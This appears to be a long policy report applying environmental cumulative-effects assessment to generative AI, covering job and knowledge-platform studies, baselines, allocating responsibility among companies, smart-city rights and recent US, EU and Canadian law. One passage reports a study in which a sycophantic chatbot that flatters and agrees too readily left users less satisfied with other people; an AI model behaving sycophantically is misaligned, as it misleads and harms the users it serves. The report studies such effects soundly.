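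The Reddit and Stack Overflow results could both be right. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's strict posting rules may drive people with borderline questions to chatbots, while people on Reddit may want an answer from someone who has been in their position. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no decline in Reddit's communities for software developers, which cover much the same subject as Stack Overflow. This supports Ibrahim and Zaki's explanation. An assessment of public knowledge therefore needs to sample several kinds of platform.

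### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

Employment is harder to study than posts, because interest rates, the pandemic and many other things affect it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an August update of a study first released a year earlier, uses records from the American payroll company ADP for a sample of between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by "exposure", meaning how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks, and follows employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

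Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The difference-in-differences is −21 percentage points. Employment of young people in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations. This gap was 15% in July 2025. It arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, rather than because they dismissed more. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, which counts against any explanation that would affect everyone in those occupations.

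Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the gap without claiming that AI caused it, and their own checks found reasons for caution. Exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT. These occupations also employ many more graduates, and when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 points to 9. It's unclear which figure is better. The smaller figure is better if employers had other reasons to hire fewer graduates. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

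The measured gap also depends on the sample. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large government survey, where it could have been zero. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the update, reports that the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration, and that part of it reflects recent changes to how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

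*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) identified which workers in Denmark used chatbots. Their March update draws on a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 exposed occupations from accounting to teaching, and links each answer to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar workers who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to. The records show that these users already earned more before chatbots arrived, so a study without earlier data might have credited AI with the difference. A difference-in-differences analysis found effects on earnings and hours close to zero and ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

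Young people's share of employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, so the two studies disagree more about the cause of the fall than about whether it happened. The share did not fall more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that adoption explains at most 0.14 points of the fall, even on the least favourable reading of the statistics.

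That calculation assumes that AI affected only the firms that adopted it. Difference-in-differences compares adopters with non-adopters, so any effect shared by both groups cancels out, a problem economists call the "missing intercept". A firm that has not bought a chatbot might still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that exposed occupations kept a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots had not changed their pay. Neither point settles whether young people were affected. The 20% covers workers of all ages, and the American study finds no general job loss either. The survey went only to people who had jobs in these occupations, so it missed anyone a firm had decided not to hire.

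The Danish study provides stronger evidence about causes because it measures adoption, while the American study is more up to date. Together, they make it likely that young people's prospects have worsened in exposed occupations, but they do not reliably show how much of the decline is due to AI. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* similarly finds that most studies linking exposure to employment cannot separate AI's effects from other economic causes.

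### Baselines that are missing or keep moving

All these studies depend on records kept for other purposes. Stack Overflow and Reddit have public archives, ADP runs payrolls, and the Danish state has recorded jobs and pay every month since 2008. For other questions, nobody recorded a baseline. Humlum and Vestergaard first surveyed workers a year after ChatGPT's release, so to learn which tasks AI had created, they had to ask people what was new. A school that wants to know whether its pupils' writing has got worse needs essays from before chatbots, marked to the same standard, and it may not have kept any. Schools had no warning of chatbots, unlike BC Hydro, which had decades of warning before it flooded the valley and could sample the fish first.

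Where a baseline does exist, the choice of date can change the measured effect. In the American payroll data, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. An assessor who starts in mid-2020 would report a fall of about 30 points, while one who starts before the pandemic would report about 17. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that 17 is more informative, since the first 13 points of the fall only reversed a temporary boom.

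With generative AI, the baseline also moves each time a developer releases a new model, because by then people have adapted to the last one. Nelson warns about this shifting baseline. If five releases in a row each reduced some activity by 5%, studies that compared each model with the one before would show five small effects, although the total decline would be 23%.

A public body could guard against this by fixing a reference period, such as the years just before ChatGPT. But the longer the gap between two periods, the more other things will have changed. Ibrahim and Zaki found that Reddit communities drifted further from one another as the gap between periods grew. An assessor therefore needs both an old baseline, to measure the total change, and a recent one, to estimate how much of the latest change was due to AI.

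### When AI changes the measurement

Generative AI can affect both what an assessor wants to protect and the data about it, whereas a rise in mercury pollution doesn't affect the instrument that measures it. For example, if people left Reddit and AI-written posts replaced theirs, the number of posts would stay the same.

Ibrahim and Zaki tested for this by running 274,411 posts through software that scores how machine-like a text is. Such software often misjudges individual writers, so they compared the change in average scores between advice and hobby communities instead of labelling individual posts. This comparison cancelled out any constant bias in the detector. By their central estimates, the share of AI-written posts had grown by about two to three percentage points more in the advice communities. A difference of 5.1 points would have made a hidden fall of 8.3% possible again. The margin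 is thin, because the upper end of the estimate exceeds 5.1 under three of the four conversions they tried. Comments were harder to judge, because the detectors could not reliably recognise comments from two of the four AI models tested.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) reports that basic questions fell from about a third of all Stack Overflow questions before generative AI to 6.7% three years after its arrival. A count of questions today therefore covers a different mix from a count in 2021. If beginners take simple questions to a chatbot, the public archive loses something, but perhaps less than the drop in the raw count suggests. The earlier Stack Overflow study found that votes on posts hardly changed and that experts also posted less, and concluded that ChatGPT was displacing more than beginners' material. But that study covered only six months, and votes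 measure how useful readers find a post, not how difficult it is.

The exposure scores in the employment studies have a similar weakness, because researchers often get them by asking an AI model to rate the tasks in each job. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) reports that the scores vary substantially with the model used. An occupation could move from the control group to the exposed group because the researchers chose a different model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely mainly on ratings from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, but they also tried five other measures and found a similar pattern among young workers with each.

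### What bans, outages and staggered releases can still identify

Comparisons are more convincing when an outside event changes people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to the outcome. One example is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted about a month in spring 2023. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) uses the ban to compare programmers in Italy with those in France and Austria, where ChatGPT was still available. The Italians became less likely to release new software on any given day. Because a national ban applies to the whole country, the comparison includes effects that spread between people there. But people can get around a ban, and a month is too short for slow effects, such as a loss of skill, to appear or reverse.

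An outage is even shorter, but it usually comes without warning, so nobody can prepare for it. Researchers could compare heavy and light users of a chatbot in the hours before, during and after it failed. This would show how much people depend on the chatbot now, but not how they would have worked if it had never existed. Many users would also switch to a rival service if one was still running.

Staggered releases give researchers more time with a control group. If a developer offers a feature in one region in January and in another in June, the second region can serve as a control for five months. After June it has the feature too, and analysts who keep treating it as a control will get misleading results. Companies also tend to start where they expect the most demand, which may be where things were already changing fastest. Choosing the order of regions at random would solve that problem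 with little extra work for the developer, and a regulator could ask for it when a release will be gradual anyway.

Randomised access is the most reliable method, because chance alone decides who gets the tool. Humlum and Vestergaard mention an experiment by Dillon and colleagues, in which workers received a random offer of Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Whether they took it up depended heavily on their firm, and they used it mainly for tasks that needed no coordination with colleagues. Such an experiment can measure how an assistant affects the person who receives it, but it will miss most societal harm, because workers without the assistant share an office, a job market and news sources with those who have it. Researchers could capture some of those wider effects only by randomising whole schools, workplaces or towns. Even then, many people in the control group would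 already have a chatbot on their phones, so the experiment would measure the effect of additional access rather than AI as such.

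## Adding up effects from many sources

A regulator could have a reliable estimate of the loss one chatbot caused to one website and still not know whether public knowledge can absorb that loss on top of all the others. Environmental assessors handle this kind of problem with cumulative effects assessment, in which they add a project's effects to those of other past, present and foreseeable activities that put pressure on the same valued component. IAIA's *Cumulative Effects Assessment and Management* traces the practice to the early 1970s, when agencies handling many similar permit applications realised that they had to consider neighbouring projects together.

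### Starting from the bear instead of the resort

In 1993 a public board in Alberta, Canada, held hearings on a proposed holiday resort in the West Castle Valley. Hegmann, Cocklin and colleagues explain in *Cumulative Effects Assessment Practitioners Guide* (1999) that evidence about grizzly bears gradually led the board to assess cumulative effects, which it had not set out to do.

A cumulative assessment starts with the valued component, here the bear population, instead of the resort. The assessor then identifies everything that puts pressure on the bears, so the study area and period have to suit them. Because grizzlies roam so widely, the study area was more than ten times the size of the ordinary one and extended into the United States. The period has to be long enough to include past damage and projects that are likely to go ahead.

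The assessor then lists the stressors, which for bears might include roads, logging, mines and hunting as well as the resort. The list should include small activities, because Hegmann and colleagues warn that many small projects in quick succession can do far more damage than one large one, although each may be too minor to need a full assessment.

Next, the assessor reconstructs how the valued component has changed and projects how it will change. The Alberta board heard that grizzlies had already disappeared from other parts of North America because people killed them and broke up their habitat. It also heard that the resort would block one of three corridors linking good habitat to the north and south. Together, these facts suggested that the resort could threaten the whole regional population.

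The assessor compares the projection with a limit. In Banff National Park, also in Alberta, research suggested that grizzlies would tolerate up to 100 people a month in an area during summer. Park managers could use that figure in the backcountry, but not around towns and highways, where there were already far more people. In those places they tried to keep routes open for animals to pass through.

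Finally, someone has to reduce the combined effects. The board decided that the resort should not go ahead unless the government rezoned a nearby area to protect it. At Cheviot, a proposed coal mine east of Jasper National Park, the company could deal with the effects on water, elk and rare plants alone, but protecting grizzlies required a regional effort. Hegmann and colleagues think it is generally unreasonable to make one sponsor mitigate effects that others cause.

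Starting from the valued component can change how serious a loss appears. Assessors of Eagle Terrace, a proposed housing development, calculated the loss of moderate-quality habitat for Swainson's thrush, a songbird. Existing developments had taken 38% of it, other foreseeable projects would take 7.2%, and Eagle Terrace would take 0.1%. An assessor who looked only at Eagle Terrace would call its effect insignificant, but together with the other developments it would leave the thrush with about 45% less of that habitat.

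The percentages also depend on what the assessor divides by. In a large enough study area, even a big project looks trivial. The Eagle Terrace assessors therefore repeated their calculation using only the land that was still undisturbed, and the loss from other foreseeable projects rose from 7.2% to 17%. Similarly, an AI developer could make its chatbot's errors look tiny by comparing them with all the text on the internet. Comparing them with the answers people receive about a topic such as voting would be more informative.

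### How effects combine

For two activities, the total effect is:

total = a + b + i

Here *a* and *b* are the effects each activity would have alone, and *i* is the interaction, the extra effect that appears only when both are present. The effects are additive if *i* is zero and synergistic if *i* is positive, meaning that the two activities together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. With more than two activities, the assessor adds up all the separate effects, an interaction for each pair, and sometimes interactions for larger groups.

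*Assessing Cumulative Environmental Effects under the Canadian Environmental Assessment Act, 2012* (Canadian Environmental Assessment Agency, 2018) illustrates synergy, in which a combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects, with a caribou herd that migrates between two blocks of forest. Each block has a large habitat for one season and a small one for the other. If loggers clear only the small habitats, the land can support 5% fewer caribou, because the herd can still migrate between the large ones. If they clear only the corridor between the blocks, the loss is 50%. If they do both, the loss is 95%, because the caribou can neither migrate nor survive the whole year in one block. The interaction accounts for 40 percentage points of that loss (95 − 5 − 50), which separate assessments of the two clearings would miss.

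Effects can also offset or hide one another. A mine's waste might reduce a fish population while warm water from a power station increases it, so monitoring finds no change. A large plume of warm water from one plant may also hide a small plume from another until the first plant closes. Similarly, if a popular chatbot gives a wrong voting deadline, a smaller rival with the same error may appear to mislead hardly anyone, because most people already believe the wrong date. The rival's effect would become visible once the popular chatbot was corrected.

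A threshold effect stays negligible until the total pressure reaches a critical level, and then grows abruptly, as when habitat damage builds up until a fish population suddenly collapses. Regulators also set limits, which may not match any natural threshold. Miranda Bogen's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes the assumption behind American radiation rules since the 1950s, that every dose, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. If that is right, some harm occurs below any legal limit, and the limit only reflects how much harm a society will accept.

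### Five products that each pass the test

Suppose an online encyclopaedia contains no unreliable material until people begin pasting in text from five AI products. Each product adds 3 percentage points of unreliable material. The rule allows each product to add up to 5 points, and the encyclopaedia's tolerable limit is 10 in total. These figures are invented.

| Products in use | Added by the newest product | Total | Within the limit of 10? |
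|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | No |

Each product passes its own test, but the fourth takes the total over the limit and the fifth brings it to 15. A stricter rule for single products would help only until there were more products, since six products at 2 points each would also exceed the limit.

The encyclopaedia would probably have contained some errors already. If human contributors had left 2 points of unreliable material, the third product would have brought the total to 11, which is over the limit.

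The products may also interact. When two of them repeat the same false claim, it looks confirmed, and editors are less likely to remove it. If every pair of products adds another half point, three products add 10.5 points in total and five add 20, because five products form ten pairs. The fifth product appears to add 5 points and the first only 3, although the two are identical. An assessor who measures each product's effect when it arrives will therefore attribute interactions entirely to later products, even though earlier ones contribute to them. One remedy from game theory is to average each product's effect over every possible order of arrival, which here gives 4 points each.

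### Who should cut back

Without interactions, the five companies together need to remove 5 points. The simplest rule would leave the first three products unchanged and keep out the last two, for a total of 9.

Canada's Yukon territory has used a rule of this kind for placer mines, which wash gold out of gravel and muddy the streams. A 1993 authorisation set maximum sediment levels for different classes of stream, based on acceptable effects on fish. Any number of mines could work a stream until the sediment reached the limit. The limit protects the fish, which a separate rule for each mine might not, and officials can apply it easily. It also respects the plans of people who invested under the existing rules. As Nelson explains in *Why Cumulative Environmental Problems Are Difficult and Implications for Law* (2025), people can see later restrictions as unfair because they upset settled expectations.

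But order of arrival has nothing to do with how much harm a product does, how useful it is or how cheaply its maker could improve it. A careful newcomer would have to stay out while a careless early entrant continued unchanged. Companies would also have a reason to release products before testing them properly, to claim a share of the limit.

It is often unclear which generative AI company entered the market first. A company may replace the model inside an old product, or an early product may gain most of its users after a later one appears. Regulators would have to decide whether either change counts as a new entry.

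An equal cut would bring each product down from 3 points to 2. This is easy to explain, but it requires the same cut from a product with millions of users as from one that adds as many errors with a tenth of the users. A rule based on errors per answer would correct for that, though total errors could then rise as use grew. The companies could also make the cheapest cuts first. If two of them could each get down to half a point by changing a setting, those two cuts would supply the whole 5 points. The other three would benefit without doing anything, so it would be fair for them to share the cost.

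Moral blame is a poor guide here, because each company may have caused little harm, intended none and had no way of knowing what the others would do. Nelson describes instead assigning responsibility according to each contributor's ability to avoid the outcome, provided they know in advance that they will be held accountable. This approach seems the best starting point for generative AI, especially when several products share a fault in the same base model. The model's developer may be able to correct all of them at once, while the companies that use the model could only work around the fault. However, this approach would give companies an incentive to exaggerate how hard it is to make changes.

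Nelson finds no single right way to divide responsibility, and suggests that contributors are more likely to accept a division they helped work out. But negotiation can fail. In 1993 the Alberta government, oil and gas companies and environmental groups formed a committee to agree on which parts of the Rockies' eastern slopes to close to further drilling. They agreed on some areas but disbanded in 1995 without finishing. A public authority therefore needs the power to impose shares if companies can't agree, and should make those shares temporary so that early entrants don't treat them as permanent rights.

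### Many sensors in one city

"Smart" cities use sensors and algorithms to run services, and they usually adopt them one project at a time. Voorwinden identified 321 such projects in Amsterdam and found no central strategy. In *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, Christofi (2023) treats the projects as stressors and residents' rights as valued components.

European human rights law allows a public authority to restrict privacy if the restriction is proportionate to a legitimate purpose. Suppose a city installs cameras to count pedestrians and detect unusual events. It then adds sensors in parks to study how people exercise, others to measure crowding on buses, and street lights that dim or display a message when people are noisy at night. Each project might be proportionate if it has good safeguards, but Christofi argues that the projects together might not be, because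 residents would have few public places left where nobody was recording them.

Some of these effects could be synergistic. Two sets of records that each conceal people's identities may reveal them when combined. People who feel watched may stay away from demonstrations, so pressure on privacy can also limit freedom of assembly. Similarly, if a job centre and a benefits office both use algorithms that disadvantage immigrants, the same families could suffer twice.

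These arguments and examples don't measure a decline in rights. Christofi cites research in which Amsterdam residents expressed uncertainty, and sometimes fear and sadness, about the city's data collection. This is evidence of how people feel, but Christofi acknowledges that nobody knew whether they avoided public spaces or behaved differently there as a result. Proportionality is also a legal judgement, so no measurement can show at which camera surveillance becomes disproportionate.

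Amsterdam offers a practical model for listing stressors. It requires anyone who collects data with devices in public spaces to report the devices to the municipality for a public register. Christofi also wants cities to publish their existing assessments of individual projects and to ask residents what they think. Researchers in several Belgian cities have sought residents' views by taking them on walks past local sensors.

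The method suits a city better than generative AI because a city has a boundary and a municipality that can take charge. A similar register for AI could cover products that schools, hospitals and public agencies use. It would miss most private use, such as people asking a chatbot for advice at home, so assessors would also need surveys.

### Repeated use by one person

Effects can also build up in the people who use AI. In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) calls AI a "mental contaminant", comparing it to lead and other substances that regulators once considered safe in small amounts. A news feed, a predictive keyboard and a chatbot may each fall below the threshold for regulation, but Šucha suggests that together they could weaken attention, emotional self-control, relationships, independent decisions and people's sense of who they are. Šucha proposes a measure of exposure that combines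 how often and how long people use such systems, how strongly the systems shape what they see, how many they use, and at what age.

Šucha separates findings from speculation for each of the five effects. The strongest findings concern decisions that people hand over to machines. For example, people who rely on satellite navigation tend to have poorer spatial memory. Evidence on attention is weaker. Heavy media multitaskers are more easily distracted, but the effect is small. Attempts to replicate a finding that a nearby smartphone reduces mental capacity have had mixed results. Little of this research concerns generative AI. The most important claim, that exposure to many systems produces lasting changes across a population, remains a hypothesis.

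The hypothesis is at least testable. Šucha says that long-term studies would weaken it if they found no change in attention beyond differences people already had. The proposed programme would begin with up to three years of monitoring in groups with different levels of AI use, and if no link appeared, the case for heavy regulation would weaken too. Šucha also proposes simulating populations to avoid waiting decades for results, but such a simulation would need a figure for how strongly AI affects attention, which nobody has measured.

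The position paper *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) focuses more on the sequence of conversations. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each sympathetic reply may be acceptable, but a year of them could make the person steadily more suspicious. A safety test that judges replies one at a time would not detect this effect.

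Social media provides some evidence for this kind of feedback. Users who received approval for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again, even though any one post might have been harmless. Li and colleagues suspect that chatbots could produce stronger feedback because they can tailor replies to one person, answer that person's objections and remember earlier conversations. They present this as a possibility to test and do not claim that the two technologies have the same effects.

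Early results from chatbots are mixed. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found that three weeks of using a sycophantic AI, one that flatters and agrees too readily, made people less satisfied with their interactions with other people. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found no significant effect. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but this does not show that the chatbot caused them, since lonely or unhappy people may use it more. These studies are more relevant to generative AI than most of Šucha's evidence, but they are far too short to show what years of use would do.

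Hours of use may also be a poor measure of dose. Šucha concedes that people make conscious choices about technology, whereas they absorb pollutants passively. One student may spend an hour asking a chatbot to explain algebra, and another may spend an hour copying its answers. An assessor who recorded only time would assign both students the same exposure.

### Several institutions at once

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, extends the idea of cumulative harm to existential risks, which threaten human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most accounts of such risks from AI involve a sudden disaster, often caused by a machine far more intelligent than people. Kasirzadeh argues that smaller harms could instead weaken institutions over many years, until the institutions fail under a shock they would once have survived.

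The argument rests on a thought experiment set in 2040, with invented figures. By then, false content has damaged public debate, governments watch their citizens closely, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have become easy targets for hackers. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh cites research on several of these harms, but nobody has measured them combining in this way.

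The scenario is useful because it identifies a valued component that most assessments would miss, namely institutions' ability to recover from a shock. A bank regulator, an election authority and an electricity company might each find conditions in its own sector tolerable without noticing that all three would depend on the same weakened systems in an emergency.

Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, in which many small emissions add up to serious harm. But emissions are much easier to add, because scientists can measure carbon dioxide in tonnes wherever it comes from, while a lost job, a false video and a hacked refrigerator have no common unit. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that nobody could track such complicated effects by arguing that the connections between them are a reason to monitor more carefully. The reply shows why monitoring would be valuable, but not that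 anyone could use it to predict a collapse. Kasirzadeh also does not specify where the critical thresholds lie.

Under the proposed remedy, separate bodies would monitor their own sectors and share data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. They could look for connections, such as hospitals and power companies depending on the same AI model, without first having to predict a collapse of civilisation.

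### Setting limits for attention, trust and skill

In all these cases, the assessor has no established limit to compare the total with. Scientists can't say how much loss of attention would damage a democracy, or how little trust in shared information is too little. Some skills may not need protecting, since few people mind that calculators made them slower at long division.

Environmental assessors often face the same gap, particularly with habitats on land. Hegmann and colleagues give them three options: propose a limit, work one out with officials, experts and affected groups, or report the effect and let the reviewing authority judge it. Assessors can also describe the conditions people want to keep and find out how much activity is compatible with them. When even that is too difficult, they can check whether conditions are steadily getting worse.

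Science alone can't settle how much loss is acceptable. Bogen recommends following a 1983 report from the US National Research Council, which separated two tasks. Risk assessors estimate how much harm a given exposure causes and state how certain they are. Risk managers, who answer to the public, then decide what to do about it. Without this separation, people can mistake a political choice for a scientific result.

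The choice of assumptions can become political. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation adds risk, and to adopt fixed limits instead. Bogen notes that the order cited no supporting evidence and was one of a set of orders meant to expand nuclear power. An AI company could gain a similar advantage if it persuaded regulators to assume that small effects on users never add up.

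For generative AI, a public body could ask a randomly chosen panel of residents to agree on indicators and limits. For example, the panel might hear evidence about chatbots' errors on voting rules and decide that the body must investigate once more than 2% of voters hold a false belief they got from a chatbot. Experts would advise on whether a survey could measure this reliably. Bogen's history of chemical regulation supports involving the public early, because officials who dismissed people's concerns lost the public's trust. Bogen also warns that public anger can draw attention away from harms with better evidence.

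Such a panel could not discover the point where trust collapses, and another panel might choose 1% or 5%. Officials would use the figure only to decide when to investigate. That is still better than having no figure, since officials could then dismiss each small increase as tolerable. Public participation takes time and money, so it makes sense to start with a few indicators that most people understand.

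### When benefits offset harms

A total that counts only harms will make generative AI look worse than it is. Chatbots may add false claims to public debate while helping people who struggle with official language to understand their rights. Li and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. If an assessor finds that people spend more time with chatbots, those people could be losing friendships, coping better with being alone, or both.

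Subtracting the benefits of generative AI from its harms to report a single net effect could conceal that some people gain while others are harmed. For example, office workers might save time while teenagers become more isolated. Environmental authorities have had a similar problem with "no net loss" policies, which require a sponsor who destroys habitat to create or improve an equivalent area. Hegmann and colleagues point out that the replacement often suits one or two favoured species and may harm others.

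Benefits belong in the assessment, but the assessor should subtract them from the harms only when both affect the same valued component and the same people. For example, a correction that reaches voters who saw a false claim can offset the claim's effect on their beliefs. Cheaper software can't offset that effect, though decision-makers may still decide it is worth some misinformation. They should make that trade openly rather than leave it to whoever calculates the total.

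### Limits on products that produce speech

Bogen notes that restrictions on generative AI can affect free expression, because these systems produce and summarise information. Limits on a factory's waste don't restrict what people can say or read. In the invented encyclopaedia, someone has to decide what counts as unreliable. A government could use that power against satire, unpopular opinions or accurate criticism of itself. Even an honest regulator might count a scientific claim as false shortly before new evidence supported it.

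Another problem with a cumulative limit is that, once the total reached 10 points, a company might have to restrict its product because of what rival products had published. A user could then lose access to lawful material that would have been acceptable a month earlier.

Regulators can reduce these risks by changing how a product works before they restrict its content. They could require the product to show its sources, let users correct the information it stores about them, or label generated text. They could also limit strict error thresholds to questions with clear answers, such as polling dates and maximum doses of medicines. If a product exceeded a threshold, regulators could first investigate and publish their findings, and independent courts could review any restriction. These measures would not be completely neutral, because officials would still choose which errors to count, but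 they would leave much less room for suppressing opinions.

Monitoring can threaten free expression too. Detecting a harmful pattern across months of conversations requires keeping and analysing them, and people who know this may stop asking about their health or politics. Li and colleagues therefore recommend collecting as little data as possible, asking for consent and deleting records promptly. They also say that tighter restrictions need stronger evidence of harm. For most effects on attention, trust and skill, the current evidence justifies measurement and easily reversed changes, but not a cap on how much people use AI.

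## Cumulative effects in national law and the assessment of whole sectors

Environmental law has mostly given the job of measuring cumulative effects to whoever is already writing a project's assessment. According to Nelson (2025), in *Law and Cumulative Environmental Problems*, most countries' assessment laws contain a provision on cumulative effects. Such provisions appear in common-law, civil-law and Islamic legal systems, though less often at national level in Asia and Australasia.

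Provisions on cumulative effects apply at different stages of the assessment process. Some laws require an assessment of a small project if it would add to existing pressures. Others require a deeper study of projects that would add to those pressures, or a study that the public can contest more easily. The most obvious provisions require the assessment itself to describe cumulative effects. Nelson points out that this changes what an assessor looks for. An assessor would ordinarily treat an upstream mine as part of the existing conditions, but when assessing cumulative effects would identify it as one of their causes.

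### How the United States gained and lost the duty

From 1978, American regulations defined a cumulative impact as the extra impact of a project when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. Under this definition, such impacts could come from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. The definition bound the whole federal government, but the National Environmental Policy Act itself has never used the term.

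That made the duty easy to remove. According to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the first Trump administration narrowed the definition of "effects" in 2020, and the Biden administration restored cumulative impacts in 2022. Congress amended the act in 2023, and the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) now requires agencies to describe the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposed agency action". A legal commentary, Mondaq's *Top 10 Changes in the Debt Ceiling Deal's NEPA Reforms*, read the last four words as narrowing the duty because they refer to only one action.

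In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County v. Eagle County*, a case about the Uinta Basin railway in Utah. The federal board that regulates railways had approved the line after an environmental statement of more than 3,600 pages. Eagle County, in neighbouring Colorado, and several environmental groups sued because the statement did not fully analyse the related drilling and refining. They won in the appeals court, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision without a dissent.

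The court held that judges must give agencies substantial deference over what a statement covers, and that agencies need not study projects separate in time or place from the one under review. A project's own effects can still count when they occur far away, such as runoff that harms fish many miles downstream. Three justices agreed with the result for a narrower reason. In their view, the board did not have to study what other people did with the oil because it could not lawfully have refused the railway over the oil it would carry.

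If a railway encourages drilling, the drilling is an indirect effect of the railway. A cumulative effect is the combined effect of several projects, even if none of them led to the others. For example, the railway, existing wells and a new road might all disturb the same herd of deer. *Seven County* was about indirect effects, but officials have applied its reasoning to both. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would not have to study what other companies build on its model.

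The White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued an interim repeal of the government-wide regulations in February 2025 and made it final on 8 January 2026. The Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, followed in February 2026. According to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations*, the department rescinded more than 80% of its own rules, including the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts, and moved its policies into a handbook.

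The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves gas pipelines, announced its own cut to cumulative effects analysis on 18 June 2026, in an order approving a gas project in Ohio and Pennsylvania (Anchondo and Farah, 2026, *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews*). Its chair, Laura Swett, said that NEPA did not require the analysis and that the commission would no longer "waste valuable staff and applicant time and money" on it.

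The commission argues that the act covers only the effects of the project under review. But a project's own effect can depend on other projects. In the Canadian example of the migrating caribou, clearing the small habitats does far more damage if loggers have also cleared the corridor between the forests. Even to predict the effect of this one clearing, an agency would need to know about the corridor. If it looked only at existing conditions, it could account for a corridor that is already gone, but not for one that another company plans to clear next year.

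### What Congress did next

In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the SPEED Act, which would go further than dropping the duty. Under the text reproduced by Bill Sponsor, agencies "may not consider" effects relating to separate existing or potential future projects. The House Natural Resources Committee argued that a narrower scope would give agencies clarity, shorten documents and limit litigation.

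President Trump signed a different bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, into law on 3 December 2026. Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, explains that the bill introduced in September limited environmental statements to effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project and excluded effects related to separate projects.

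The enacted law also limits legal challenges to poor reviews. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that challengers now have 150 days to sue, down from as many as six years. They must have raised the issue during the public comment period. A court that finds a review inadequate can only send it back for correction, and the project may go ahead in the meantime. Agencies have until 1 June 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

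David Bookbinder, a lawyer and critic of the bill, was not much troubled by the shorter deadline, since people who have followed a review can usually decide within 150 days whether to sue. In his memo on the original bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (Bookbinder, 2026), he objected more strongly to the limit on what courts can do. He argued that an agency has little reason to study anything carefully if the worst outcome is having to do more work while construction continues. But he conceded that courts had already become reluctant to cancel permits over a flawed review, because the agency would probably reach the same decision again.

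A second memo, *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (Bookbinder, 2026), criticises a provision that lets agencies disregard research published after they announce a review. For a dam, that might mean missing a few years of ecological research. A similar rule for generative AI would exclude most of the evidence about the models in use when the review came out.

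### Europe and Canada kept it

The European Union's project-assessment directive addresses cumulative effects in two annexes. Under Annex III, officials screening projects that do not automatically need an assessment must consider their combined impact with other existing or approved projects. Annex IV requires the sponsor's report to cover the same impact. Neither annex includes projects that have been proposed but not yet approved, so the European duty covers fewer future projects than the old American one did.

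In 1999 the European Court of Justice ruled that the directive required Ireland to take account of the combined effect of small projects when it set size thresholds. Ireland's threshold for peat extraction was 50 hectares, and no peat project had ever undergone an assessment, although machines were steadily stripping the bogs. The AI Act's computation threshold also ignores combined effects, although a dozen models just below it could together have more users than one model above it.

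Canada's Impact Assessment Act, passed in 2019, requires a project's assessment to consider its likely effects in combination with other past and future physical activities. Courts elsewhere have enforced similar duties for small projects. Nelson describes a South African case about a petrol station, in which the court found that the authority had failed to consider how a growing number of filling stations would affect the aquifer beneath them or the livelihoods of existing station owners.

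### A treaty that set a limit

In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), a Canadian court ruled on the accumulated harm itself, rather than on whether an assessment had described it. The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia, the same region as Site C. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8 in 1900, and it protects their right to hunt, fish and trap. Over the following century, the province approved thousands of wells, roads, pipelines and logging areas, one at a time. By the time of the trial, about 85% of the disputed area lay within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance.

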